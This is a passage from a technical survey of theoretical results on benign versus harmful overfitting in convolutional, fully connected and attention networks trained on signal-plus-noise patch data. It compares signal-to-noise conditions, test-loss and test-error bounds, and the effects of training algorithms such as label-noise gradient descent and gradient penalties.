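| Condition | $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ at least 1 | $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ at most 1 |
| Largest signal coefficient | At least a constant, for each class | At most $\sigma_0\lVert\mu\rVert$ |
| Noise coefficients | All at most $\sigma_0\sigma\sqrt d$ in size | For every training example, some filter reaches a constant |
| Training loss | At most $\epsilon$ | At most $\epsilon$ |
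| Test loss | At most $6\epsilon+e^{-n^2}$ | At least 0.1 |
| Steps needed | $\dfrac{m}{\eta\sigma_0^{q-2}\lVert\mu\rVert^q}+\dfrac{m^3}{\eta\epsilon\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$ | $\dfrac{nm}{\eta\sigma_0^{q-2}(\sigma\sqrt d)^q}+\dfrac{nm^3}{\eta\epsilon\sigma^2d}$ |

In each sum of steps, the first term is the take-off time from the race and the second is the length of the second stage.

The test loss in Theorem 4.3 is small because the trained filters' response to a new noise patch is below 1/2, except with negligible probability. Raising this response to the power $q$ makes it even smaller, so the outputs on a new example and a training example differ by at most 1 after each is multiplied by its label. A difference of 1 in the output multiplies the loss by at most about $e$, and other constants raise this factor to 6.

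In Theorem 4.4, the filters have barely learned the signal. They contain the noise of the training examples, which is almost orthogonal to the noise of a new example. Therefore, with probability at least one half, both $F_{+1}$ and $F_{-1}$ are at most 1 on a new example. The loss on such an example is at least $\log(1+e^{-1})\approx0.31$, so the average loss over new examples is above 0.1.

Both theorems also assume that $n$ and $m$ exceed some power of $\log d$, that the learning rate is at most about $1/\ell^2$, where $\ell$ is the larger of $\lVert\mu\rVert$ and $\sigma\sqrt d$, and that $\sigma_0$ lies in a certain window. For $q=3$ the window is, up to logarithms,

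$$\frac{n}{\sqrt d}\;\le\;\sigma_0\,\ell\;\le\;\frac{1}{m^2n}.$$

The lower limit matters when noise memorisation dominates, because it keeps the initial response to each noise vector larger than the interference from all the others, which could otherwise stop that response from growing. The upper limit keeps the initial outputs small and preserves the lead in the second stage. The two limits are compatible only if $d$ is at least about $m^4n^4$, which explains the requirement mentioned earlier. This is far larger than the dimension of any image patch. For $q\ge4$ the requirement falls to $m^2n^4$.

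Cao and colleagues call the first case benign overfitting, although the network in Theorem 4.3 memorises nothing. All the labels are correct, so it can fit every training example through the signal alone, and the noise coefficients never rise above their initial scale. Kou and colleagues flip some of the labels, so a network has to memorise to fit the data. For their plain ReLU, the boundary becomes $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4\approx\sigma^4d$.

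### From test loss to test error

Theorem 4.4 shows that the test loss is large, but a large loss does not imply that the network misclassifies anything. For example, a network that always outputs ±0.1 with the correct sign makes no errors, yet its loss is 0.64 on every example.

Heuristically, the error should be close to one half. The initial weights alone give a response of about $\sigma_0\sigma\sqrt d$ to a new noise patch and about $\sigma_0\lVert\mu\rVert$ to the signal. When the SNR is 0.05, the response to noise is 20 times larger, and the activation raises that ratio to the power $q$. The noise, which is independent of the label, therefore determines the sign of the output.

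Later papers proved part of this. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* uses an activation that follows a power $q\ge3$ for small responses and becomes linear for large ones. Under the same condition on $n$ and the SNR, up to logarithms, the test loss is at least 0.1 throughout training. If $\sigma_0$ is also at most a small constant divided by $m\lVert\mu\rVert\sqrt d$, the test error is at least 11% from shortly after the noise component starts to grow rapidly. The paper describes this extra condition as technical and says it might be relaxed. For $q=2$, Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound of 24% on the test error.

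### How sharp the boundary is

Cao and colleagues call the change between the two regimes a sharp phase transition, and they draw only a narrow band between them that the theorems do not cover. The band is narrow in that both theorems have the same exponent $q$ and differ only by constants and logarithms, but these are large for realistic numbers. With $q=3$, $n=1000$, 100 filters per class and a failure probability of 0.01 in the supporting lemmas, the proof of Theorem 4.3 requires an SNR above about 12, and that of Theorem 4.4 requires one below about 0.005, even with the most favourable values of the unspecified constants. The predicted boundary of 0.1 lies between these values, but the theorems do not locate it more closely.

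Most of the gap comes from the method of proof. To show that the network learns the signal before the noise, Cao and colleagues find a time before which no noise coefficient can become large, using the largest starting response among all filters and examples. They then show that the signal coefficient reaches 2 in half that time, using a lower bound on its growth that ignores most of the acceleration. Each of these steps widens the gap by a constant or logarithmic factor.

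The paper contains no experiments, but later ones with the same data model support the predicted scaling. Huang and colleagues trained networks with $q=2$ on between 100 and 700 examples, at SNRs from 0.03 to 0.10. With ordinary gradient descent, the networks failed to generalise when the SNR was below a level proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, as the race between signal learning and noise memorisation predicts for $q=2$.

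In a single run with 200 examples, 2,000 numbers per patch and an SNR of about 0.09, the training loss fell almost to zero, the noise coefficients became much larger than the signal coefficients, and the network predicted poorly. According to the simplified equations, the noise should dominate here, even though $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 1.6, which may look like the signal-learning side of the boundary. With the factor of 1/2 included, the signal's growth rate is 0.8 times that of the noise, and its starting response is 11 times smaller. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports a run well inside the signal-learning regime, with $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=20$. When the labels were clean, the largest signal coefficient stayed above the largest noise coefficient throughout training.

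### In what sense this is an implicit bias

A network can bring the training loss as close to zero as we like by fitting either the signal or the noise, so the loss alone doesn't determine which it learns. With gradient descent from small weights, the outcome depends on which response starts growing rapidly first. The direction of this implicit bias depends on the data. For the same algorithm and network, it is towards the signal at an SNR of 0.5 and towards the noise at 0.05.

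The tendency towards large margins does not determine whether the network learns the signal or memorises the noise. The theorems behind it show only that gradient descent converges in direction to a stationary point of the margin-maximisation problem. Cao and colleagues say that such results are not sufficient here, and a short calculation shows one reason. Suppose we want every training example to have an output of size 1 with the right sign, using weights of the smallest total squared length. One filter needs a response of $c=m^{1/q}$ to produce this output by itself. Fitting through the signal takes one filter per class and a total squared length of $2c^2/\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Fitting through the noise takes $c^2/(\sigma^2d)$ for each example, or $nc^2/(\sigma^2d)$ in total. The signal solution is shorter, and so has the larger margin, when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2>2$.

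For $n=1000$ this means an SNR above 0.045, but with $q=3$ gradient descent learns the signal before the noise only above about 0.1. Between these values, the solution with the largest margin uses the signal, while gradient descent memorises the noise. The noise solution is also a stationary point, since a filter with no response to $\mu$ has $\phi'(0)=0$ and so has zero gradient in that direction. The range between $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1/3}$ widens as $n$ grows, so for large enough $n$ the logarithms in Theorem 4.4 do not close it. At $q=2$ the two boundaries have the same order, so the gap disappears apart from constants and logarithms.

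The tangent kernel does not describe this competition between signal and noise because it freezes the factors $\phi'$ at their initial values, and the acceleration comes from these factors growing with the responses. If they were frozen, each coefficient would grow at a constant rate during the first stage, and the ratio of the signal coefficient to a typical noise coefficient would stay at about $\tfrac n2\,\mathrm{SNR}^{q+1}$. For $q=3$, $n=1000$ and an SNR of 0.2, that ratio is 0.8, so the network would learn both in similar amounts. In the simplified equations for actual training, the signal response reaches a constant size while the noise responses grow by only a third of their tiny starting values. This difference increases as $\sigma_0$ decreases.

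The distance the weights travel shows the same thing. In the tangent-kernel regime, the total change in the weights stays bounded by a constant, whereas in the analysis of Cao and colleagues it can grow as a power of $m$. This growth can occur whether the network memorises noise or learns the signal, so leaving the tangent-kernel regime does not guarantee feature learning in the stricter sense.

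## Benign overfitting with ReLU, and whether it depends on convolution

Kou and colleagues flipped each label with probability $p$, so even a network that has learned the signal must memorise some noise to fit its training data. These flips are fixed before training begins, whereas Huang and colleagues change the training algorithm by flipping labels afresh at every step. Kou and colleagues also replaced the activation $\max(0,z)^q$ used by Cao and colleagues with the ordinary ReLU.

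Their Theorem 4.2 states that gradient descent brings the training loss below any chosen target. The test error then depends on the size of $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4$ relative to $\sigma^4d$, with unspecified constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$:

$$n\lVert\mu\rVert^4\ge C_1\sigma^4d\ \Rightarrow\ \text{error}\le p+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\lVert\mu\rVert^4}{C_2\sigma^4d}\Big),\qquad n\lVert\mu\rVert^4\le C_3\sigma^4d\ \Rightarrow\ \text{error}\ge p+0.1.$$

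The best possible error is $p$, so the network is close to optimal in the first case, even though it has memorised every wrong label. The theorem assumes that $d$ exceeds both $n^2$ and $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ by logarithmic factors, that $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2$ by a logarithmic factor, and that $p$ is below a small constant. The theorem allows far wider networks than that of Cao and colleagues.

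### Where the condition comes from

The derivative of ReLU is either 0 or 1, so a filter's growth does not accelerate as its response increases. The race between signal and noise from the previous section therefore does not occur. Kou and colleagues prove that a noise vector that activates a filter at the start of training keeps activating it. The signal coefficient $\gamma$ and the noise coefficients $\rho_i$ of a filter then grow in a fixed proportion, up to constants:

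$$\gamma\approx\mathrm{SNR}^2\sum_i\rho_i.$$

Once the training data are fitted, the sum of the $\rho_i$ is of order $n$, so the filter responds to the signal in a new example with a strength of about $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. The memorised noise also produces a response to the new noise patch, of size about $\sqrt{n/d}$, by the same calculation as for the vector $v$ earlier. The squared ratio of the two responses is

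$$\left(\frac{n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2}{\sqrt{n/d}}\right)^2=n\,d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4=\frac{n\lVert\mu\rVert^4}{\sigma^4d},$$

which is the quantity in the theorem.

For example, if $n=100$, $d=10^6$, $\sigma=1$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert=20$, the SNR is 0.02. Ignoring constants, the response to the signal is 0.04 and the response to fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so noise of the wrong sign outweighs the signal in about one case in 30,000. The filter is mostly memorised noise, and its cosine with $\mu$ is only about 0.2. With $\lVert\mu\rVert=5$, the signal response is a quarter of the standard deviation of the noise response, and the prediction is wrong about 40% of the time.

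The proof for the harmful case uses a small shift of the noise. Let $g(\xi)$ be the part of the output that comes from the noise patch of a new example. Kou and colleagues find a fixed vector $v$, of length at most $0.06\sigma$, such that adding $v$ to both $\xi$ and $-\xi$ raises the sum $g(\xi)+g(-\xi)$ by at least four times the largest possible contribution of the signal. So for at least one of the four inputs $\xi$, $-\xi$, $\xi+v$ and $-\xi+v$, the noise part of the output is larger than the signal part. A shift this small changes the probability of any event by at most 0.03, so the noise part is larger than the signal part for at least 22% of all noise patches. Since the noise is independent of the label, it pushes the output towards the wrong class in at least half of these cases. The error is therefore at least 11% against the true labels, and at least $p+0.1$ against the labels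 after flipping when $p$ is small.

### Why all the losses fall together

The flipped examples push the filters in the wrong direction. With $g_i$ as before, the signal coefficient now changes by

$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma+\frac{\eta\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{nm}\Big[\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}g_i\,\phi'(w\cdot\hat y_i\mu)-\sum_{i\ \text{flipped}}g_i\,\phi'(w\cdot\hat y_i\mu)\Big],$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the true label. If 10% of the labels are wrong and all the $g_i$ are equal, the correct examples win easily. The flipped examples would cancel them only if their $g_i$ were on average nine times larger. This could happen in principle, because a network that had learned a strong signal would get the flipped examples badly wrong and classify the correct ones confidently.

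Kou and colleagues rule this out by proving that the losses of all training examples fall at about the same rate. At any time during training, the outputs $y_if(x_i)$ of two examples differ by at most a constant, so the ratio of their $g_i$ is also bounded. The argument has two parts:

1. The signal hardly affects the outputs on the training data. Its contribution is at most of order $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ times a logarithm, which the condition $d\gg n\lVert\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ keeps small. The output on example $i$ is therefore roughly the average of the coefficients $\rho_i$ of its own noise vector.
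2. An example that gets ahead slows down, because its larger output reduces its $g_i$, and $g_i$ controls the growth of its $\rho_i$.

A simplified equation shows how the second part works. Let $z_i=y_if(x_i)$ and suppose $dz_i/dt=a_i/(1+e^{z_i})$, where $a_i$ depends on the length of the noise vector and on how many filters it activates. After a long time $z_i\approx\log(a_it)$, so the difference between two examples settles at $\log(a_i/a_k)$. If one example's noise activates 60% of the filters of its class and another's activates 40%, their values of $z_i$ end up about 0.4 apart, and the $g_i$ of the slower example is 1.5 times that of the faster one. Because this ratio stays bounded and the correct examples are in the majority, the signal coefficient keeps growing.

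Kou and colleagues credit the idea of bounding this ratio to Chatterji and Long, who used it for linear classifiers. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, extended it to fully connected networks with a smooth activation. Their proof uses the smoothness, which ReLU lacks, so Kou and colleagues compare the noise coefficients directly.

### The synthetic experiment

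Kou and colleagues tested the prediction on data drawn from their model, with 20 training examples, 10% of the labels flipped, $\sigma=1$ and ten filters per class. They varied $d$ from 100 to 1,100 and $\lVert\mu\rVert$ from 1 to 11. After 100 steps of gradient descent, the training loss was below 0.01 in every setting. They estimated the test error in each setting from 1,000 new examples and present a map of these errors as support for the theorem. The theorem predicts that the signal strength at the boundary grows as $d^{1/4}$, so it should rise by a factor of only 1.8 over this range of $d$.

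In one run with $d=100$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert=5$, the training loss went to zero and the test error reached 0.1, the best possible value. The largest and smallest $y_if(x_i)$ never differed by more than 6. This run is outside the theorem's conditions, because $n^2=400$ and $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2=500$ are both larger than $d$. A difference of 6 also allows the $g_i$ of two examples to differ by a factor of about 400, and a factor of nine would be enough for the flipped examples to cancel the correct ones. The run shows benign overfitting, but it is weak evidence that the balance of losses explains it.

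### Comparison with the cubic activation

The condition for ReLU is that $n\,d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$ is large, while Cao and colleagues require $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ to be large. For $n=100$ and $d=10^6$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the boundary is at an SNR of about 0.01 for ReLU and about 0.22 for the cubic activation ($q=3$). Only the ReLU condition includes $d$, which appears because memorised noise interferes less with new examples in higher dimensions. The cubic condition describes whether the response to the signal or to the noise starts growing rapidly first during training, after which the other hardly grows. A ReLU filter learns the signal and the noise together, so it always acquires some signal.

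The two conditions can disagree however large $d$ becomes. Let $\sigma=1$, $n=d^{0.1}$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert=d^{0.24}$, with all labels correct and a number of filters that grows only logarithmically. Then $\mathrm{SNR}=d^{-0.26}$, and

$$n\,d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4=d^{0.06},\qquad n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3=d^{-0.68}.$$

The first quantity grows with $d$ and the second shrinks, so both theorems apply once $d$ is large enough. The ReLU network then overfits benignly, with a test error that tends to zero, while the cubic network ends with a test loss of at least 0.1. The convergence is very slow, since $d^{0.06}$ is 2.3 when $d$ is a million.

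The theorem of Kou and colleagues bounds the test error, while that of Cao and colleagues bounds the test loss. Here, the ReLU network's output on a new example has size about $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=d^{-0.42}$. Its sign is almost always right, but an output this close to zero gives a loss of about $\log2\approx0.69$, so the ReLU network also has a large test loss. The same is true wherever the theorem of Kou and colleagues applies, because its condition on $d$ keeps the output on new examples small. ReLU's advantage is its low test error. The heuristic argument in the previous section suggests that the cubic network misclassifies almost half of all new examples, but Cao and colleagues do not prove this.

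### Stronger signals: correct examples first, flipped ones later

When $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is of constant order, just above the range that Kou and colleagues cover, the signal is strong enough to affect the outputs on the training data. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* analyses this case for the same ReLU network, with a constant fraction of flipped labels in each class. After averaging over filters, the output in favour of the recorded label is roughly $\rho_i+\gamma$ for a correctly labelled example and $\rho_i-\gamma$ for a flipped one. The losses are therefore no longer balanced across examples, so the proof of Kou and colleagues fails, and training has two stages.

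In the first stage, $\gamma$ grows slightly faster than any single $\rho_i$, and the network classifies every example by its true label, even those whose recorded labels were flipped. If training stops here, the test error is at most $\exp(-d/(C'n))$ for some constant $C'$. The training loss also separates the two groups, since it is at most $\log 2$ for every correctly labelled example and at least $\log 2$ for every flipped one. These results support two common remedies for wrong labels, stopping early and discarding examples with a high loss.

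In the second stage, the $g_i$ of the correct examples shrink while those of the flipped examples stay large. The network memorises the noise of the flipped examples until $\rho_i$ exceeds $\gamma$ for a constant fraction of them. The paper proves that the final test error, measured against the true labels, is at least half the smaller of the two flip rates.

This lower bound holds for a test set in which every noise patch is the noise vector of a random training example plus fresh Gaussian noise. The paper uses this test set to imitate irrelevant features, such as backgrounds, that recur in training and test images. If a test example reuses the noise of a flipped training example, the network tends to predict that example's wrong label. For entirely fresh noise, the response to the memorised vectors is still only about $\sqrt{n/d}$, and the calculation above predicts a tiny error. The result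 is therefore compatible with benign overfitting in the sense of Kou and colleagues.

The two stages also appeared in experiments. In a simulation with 100 examples and 10% flipped labels, accuracy on the flipped examples first fell to zero and then rose. A VGG network, a standard deep convolutional network, showed the same pattern on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 20% flipped labels. Its accuracy on ordinary test photographs stayed below that of a network trained on correct labels, so memorising wrong labels appears to do more harm on photographs than on data with fresh Gaussian noise.

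### The same condition without convolution

The quantity $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4/(\sigma^4d)$ also appears for a method that uses no network and no patches. Take the Gaussian mixture from earlier, where an input is a single vector $x=y\mu+\xi$, with $\sigma=1$. A very simple linear classifier adds up the training inputs multiplied by their labels:

$$w=\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i=n\mu+\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\xi_i.$$

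Its response to the signal in a new example is about $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Its response to the noise has a standard deviation equal to the length of $w$, about $\sqrt{n^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2+nd}$. The squared ratio is

$$\frac{n\lVert\mu\rVert^4}{n\lVert\mu\rVert^2+d}.$$

Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, prove that the exponent in the error of the maximum-margin linear classifier is this expression times a constant. A linear model trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to that classifier. Their theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$, and they prove matching lower bounds. When $d$ is larger than $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, as Kou and colleagues assume, the exponent becomes $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4/d$, the same as for the convolutional ReLU network with $\sigma=1$.

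Frei and colleagues prove a similar result for fully connected networks of any width. They use a smoothed leaky ReLU, which keeps a small positive slope for negative inputs, and allow an adversary to corrupt a small constant fraction of the labels. The network fits all the labels, and its test error is at most the fraction of corrupted labels plus $2\exp(-n\lVert\mu\rVert^4/(Cd))$. Their conditions on $d$ are nearly the same as those of Kou and colleagues. They prove only this upper bound, but they cite a result by Giraud and Verzelen that no classifier, however it is trained, can improve the exponent by more than a constant factor. On the Gaussian mixture, a convolutional network could therefore improve on the fully connected network's exponent only by a constant factor.

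The two-patch data are easier in one respect, because comparing the noiseless signal patches of different examples reveals $\mu$. The limit of Giraud and Verzelen does not apply to these data, and harmful overfitting on them is a failure of gradient descent, which adds up patches without comparing them. Although the signal is in a separate, noiseless patch, the convolutional network needs the same order of examples as a linear classifier on the mixture.

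Fully connected networks can also overfit harmfully. *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) proves that both benign and harmful overfitting occur on a Gaussian mixture when $d$ is only a constant multiple of $n$. The networks are trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf(x))$. If a small constant fraction of the labels is wrong, overfitting is benign when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ exceeds a constant. When $d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is below a constant, the test error is at least 1/8. For $n=100$ and $d=10^6$, the two boundaries are at SNRs of about 0.1 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Kou and colleagues' boundary, 0.01, is their geometric mean. Karhadkar and colleagues attribute both outcomes to the weights being at most a constant factor longer than those of the linear classifier with the largest margin.

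### Networks with attention

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, analyse a simplified vision transformer with one layer of attention over the patches of an image. Each input has one signal patch and a fixed number of noise patches, and the two classes have orthogonal signals. The test loss is nearly zero if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at least of constant order, and it stays at a constant level if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at most of constant order.

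Jiang and colleagues conclude that transformers need fewer examples than convolutional networks when the SNR is below 1, but the convolutional result they compare with is for the activation $\max(0,z)^q$ with $q>2$. At an SNR of 0.1, the transformer needs about 100 examples and the convolutional network with $q=3$ about 1,000, ignoring constants. Most of this difference is due to the activation. A convolutional network with $q=2$ has the same boundary as the transformer, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2\approx1$. The same should hold for the test loss of a ReLU network, whose output on new examples is of order $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. Its test error becomes small with even fewer examples.

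Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, find a similar condition when every training step uses deliberately perturbed images. The perturbation moves each patch by up to a distance $\tau$ in the direction that most increases the loss. The results depend on the size of $\tau$:

- If $\tau$ is smaller than $\lVert\mu\rVert$ by a logarithmic factor, attention still learns to favour the signal patch. It is enough that $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at least of constant order.
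- If $\tau$ is larger but still below about $\lVert\mu\rVert$, attention stays almost uniform over the patches. The network then needs $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be at least of order $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the target training loss, and it trains more slowly by a factor equal to the number of patches.
- If $\tau$ is at least $\lVert\mu\rVert$, every classifier has an error of at least 25% on perturbed images.

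In the first two cases, the error on unperturbed images is at most $\exp(-C\,d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2)$. For $\sigma=1$, this bound is $\exp(-C\lVert\mu\rVert^2)$, which the linear formula above also gives when $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is much larger than $d$. In the second case, the transformer becomes a linear convolutional network with a single filter, because it applies the same linear weights to every patch and adds up the responses.

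Zhang, Ding and colleagues prove that their condition is sufficient, but their evidence that the network fails below it is only experimental. With 16 patches, between 2 and 22 training examples and SNRs from 0.16 to 16, the border between high and low test accuracy followed a curve of constant $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. They report the same pattern for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet after adding Gaussian noise to the images.

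The following table compares the conditions, without constants and logarithms. A mixture has signal and noise in the same coordinates.

| Source | Classifier | Data | Predicts well if this is large | Measure | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Convolutional, $\max(0,z)^q$ with $q>2$ | Two patches | $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ | Loss | Theorem: loss at least 0.1 |
| Kou and colleagues | Convolutional, ReLU | Two patches, flipped labels | $n\,d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$ | Error | Theorem: error at least $p+0.1$ |
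| Cao, Gu and Belkin | Linear, largest margin | Mixture | $n\,d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$, if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is small | Error | Theorem: matching lower bound |
| Frei and colleagues | Fully connected, smoothed leaky ReLU | Mixture, corrupted labels | $n\,d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$ | Error | Lower bound for every method |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | Fully connected, leaky ReLU | Mixture, flipped labels | $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | Error | Theorem: error at least 1/8 if $d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is small |
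| Jiang and colleagues | Attention | Several patches | $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | Loss | Theorem: constant loss |
| Zhang, Ding and colleagues | Attention, perturbed training images | Several patches | $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | Error | Experiments |

The three results with the condition $n\,d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$ are for a convolutional network, a linear classifier and a fully connected network. The two convolutional networks use different activations and have different conditions. The conditions in the table therefore vary more with the activation and the choice between loss and error than with the architecture.

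### Why two patches cannot separate the architectures

The comparison so far uses different data for different architectures. The simple rule that adds up the training inputs allows a direct comparison on the two-patch data. Suppose the signal is equally likely to be in either patch. A convolutional version of the rule uses one filter, which collects $\mu$ from all $n$ examples. Its squared signal-to-noise ratio on a new example is $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4/(\sigma^4d)$, as before.

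A version with separate weights for each patch collects $\mu$ from only half of the examples in each position, and noise from the other half. Its response to the signal is $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2/2$ and its response to the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{nd/2}$. The squared ratio is therefore

$$\frac{n^2\lVert\mu\rVert^4/4}{\sigma^4nd/2}=\frac{n\lVert\mu\rVert^4}{2\sigma^4d}.$$

Without weight sharing, the rule needs twice as many examples as the convolutional version, unless the signal is always in the first patch, in which case it needs no more. The theorems in the table leave their constants unspecified, so a factor of 2 would not show up in any of them.

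The sample counts of Lahoti and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. For $k=2$, the lower bounds for the fully connected and locally connected networks are of order $4\sigma^2d$ and $2\sigma^2d$, and $\sigma^2(d+2)$ examples are enough for the convolutional network. With $d=192$ and $\sigma=1$, these expressions equal 768, 384 and 194. The largest is about 4 times the smallest, compared with 236 times for $k=16$. The proof for the fully connected network also loses a constant factor of more than a million, so the theorems do not prove any gap for two patches.

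With $k$ patches, the adding rule needs $k$ times as many examples without weight sharing as with it, which matches the saving that Lahoti and colleagues attribute to weight sharing. The rule gets no further saving from locality, because a sum of linear responses to separate patches is the same function as one linear response to the whole input. That saving requires a threshold that keeps the other $k-1$ patches out of the sum.

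The theorems for two-patch data therefore describe when gradient descent learns enough signal to outweigh the noise it memorises, and similar conditions hold for networks without convolution. Showing that convolution itself reduces the number of examples needed requires data with many patches and a signal that moves among them.

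## How the training algorithm changes what is learned

The results so far cover different data, activations and architectures, mostly under plain gradient descent. Other papers keep the signal-noise data and a two-layer convolutional network but change the training algorithm. The goal is usually an algorithm that learns the signal at SNRs where gradient descent memorises the noise.

The algorithms below change the factors in the earlier updates of $\gamma$ and $\rho_i$, or add a term to the step. These factors are the weight $g_i$ of an example, the slope $\phi'$ of the activation and the squared length of the patch.

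### Penalising each example's gradient

Meng, Cao and Zou (2023), in *Per-Example Gradient Regularization Improves Learning Signals from Noisy Data*, added a penalty to the loss, $\frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_i\lVert\nabla\ell_i\rVert^2$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. They used the activation $\max(0,z)^2$. Early in training, when $g_i\approx1/2$, the penalty multiplies the growth of the two kinds of coefficient by

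$$1-\frac{\lambda\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{m}\ \text{(signal)},\qquad 1-\frac{\lambda\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2}{m}\ \text{(noise)}.$$

If the noise patch has a much larger norm than the signal, a suitable $\lambda$ reverses the growth of the noise and barely affects the signal. For example, with $m=10$, $\lVert\mu\rVert=1$, $\lVert\xi_i\rVert=20$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the factor is 0.995 for the signal and −1 for the noise.

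The penalty's effect depends on squaring each example's gradient separately. Averaging the gradients before squaring would divide the penalty on the noise by about $n$, because the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, but would leave the penalty on the shared signal about the same.

Meng and colleagues assume that $\lVert\mu\rVert$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert^4$ are much smaller than $\sigma\sqrt d$. They train with the penalty for order $m/(\eta\lVert\mu\rVert^2)$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, and then without it. They prove that the training loss then falls below any target and the test error is at most an inverse power of $n$. They also prove that training without the penalty throughout gives a test error of at least 1/201, a weak form of failure.

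In simulations with 20 examples, $d=400$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert=1$, the penalty brought test accuracy close to 100% at noise levels from 0.1 to 1.5. Plain gradient descent and a penalty on the averaged gradient did so only at 0.1. The simple formula does not fully explain this result. By that formula, at the simulation's settings ($m=10$, $\lambda=0.01$), the penalty slows the growth of the noise by 10%, 40% and 90% at the three higher noise levels, so the noise should still grow faster than the signal. The penalty also gave higher accuracy on clean test images when Gaussian noise was added to MNIST training images.

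### Flipping labels at random

Label-noise gradient descent needs no extra gradient computation. At every step it flips each training label with a small probability $p$, independently of earlier steps. Let $s_i$ be −1 if the algorithm flips label $i$ at the current step and +1 otherwise. In the updates that Huang and colleagues analyse, also for $\max(0,z)^2$, the factor $g_i$ becomes $s_i\tilde g_i$, with $\tilde g_i=1/(1+e^{s_iy_if(x_i)})$. A flip therefore reverses the direction of the example's contribution to the update and changes its size. If $p=0.1$ and the network has memorised example $i$ well enough to give an output of 2.2 in favour of the correct label, $\tilde g_i$ is about 0.1 on an unflipped step and 0.9 on a flipped one. There are on average nine unflipped steps for each flipped one, so their contributions balance and memorisation stalls at this output, which is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$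 in general.

Huang and colleagues divide training into two stages. In the first, signal and noise both grow exponentially, as in plain gradient descent. In the second, the label flips keep the noise coefficients within a constant range, while the signal keeps growing exponentially until it reaches a constant size. Their Theorem 3.3 bounds the test error by $2\exp(-Cd/n^2)$. The training loss stays at a constant level, so the network never interpolates the training data. The method therefore avoids memorisation and is not a case of benign overfitting. Under the same conditions, the earlier lower bound of 24% on the test error of plain gradient descent still holds.

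The stated SNR range extends up to about $1/\sqrt n$, but the upper and lower limits on the initial weight scale narrow it. Both limits can be met only if $d$ is at least about $n^4$ and the SNR is at most about $d^{-3/8}/n$. For $n=100$, that means an SNR below 0.00001.

It is also unclear why the signal should keep growing quickly. When the nine ordinary pushes on the noise response balance the flipped one, the pushes on the signal $\gamma$ balance too, because each example pushes both with the same factor $s_i\tilde g_i$. A smaller effect still makes the signal grow. In the simulation of Huang and colleagues ($n=200$, $m=20$, $\sigma^2d=500$, $\eta=0.5$), an ordinary step multiplies the response to a memorised noise vector by 1.0125, and a flipped step multiplies it by 0.8875. Nine ordinary steps and one flipped step together multiply it by 0.9925. The output therefore settles slightly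 below 2.2, where the ordinary pushes slightly outweigh the flipped ones, and this difference keeps the signal growing.

By this estimate, the signal response grows by about 0.6% every ten steps in the second stage, a tenth of the rate in the corresponding lemma of Huang and colleagues. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the lemma but does not refute it, because the estimate ignores interference between noise vectors. The surplus also shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The simulation's learning rate is about 250 times the theorem's upper limit of $1/(\sigma^2d)$, ignoring logarithms, so the simulation's success may depend on large steps that the theorem excludes.

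In that simulation, the training loss with flipped labels oscillated around 0.5 while the test accuracy rose steadily. When Huang and colleagues varied the SNR and the number of examples, label flipping reached perfect accuracy over a wider range of these settings than plain gradient descent. They also trained a VGG-16 network on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the fine detail of the images. Label flipping gave higher test accuracy at every noise level, and the gap widened as the noise increased.

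They compare their result with one for sharpness-aware minimisation, which evaluates the gradient at a nearby point with a higher loss. That method needs two gradient computations per step, and the theorem about it requires a signal of at least constant length.

### Noise added for privacy

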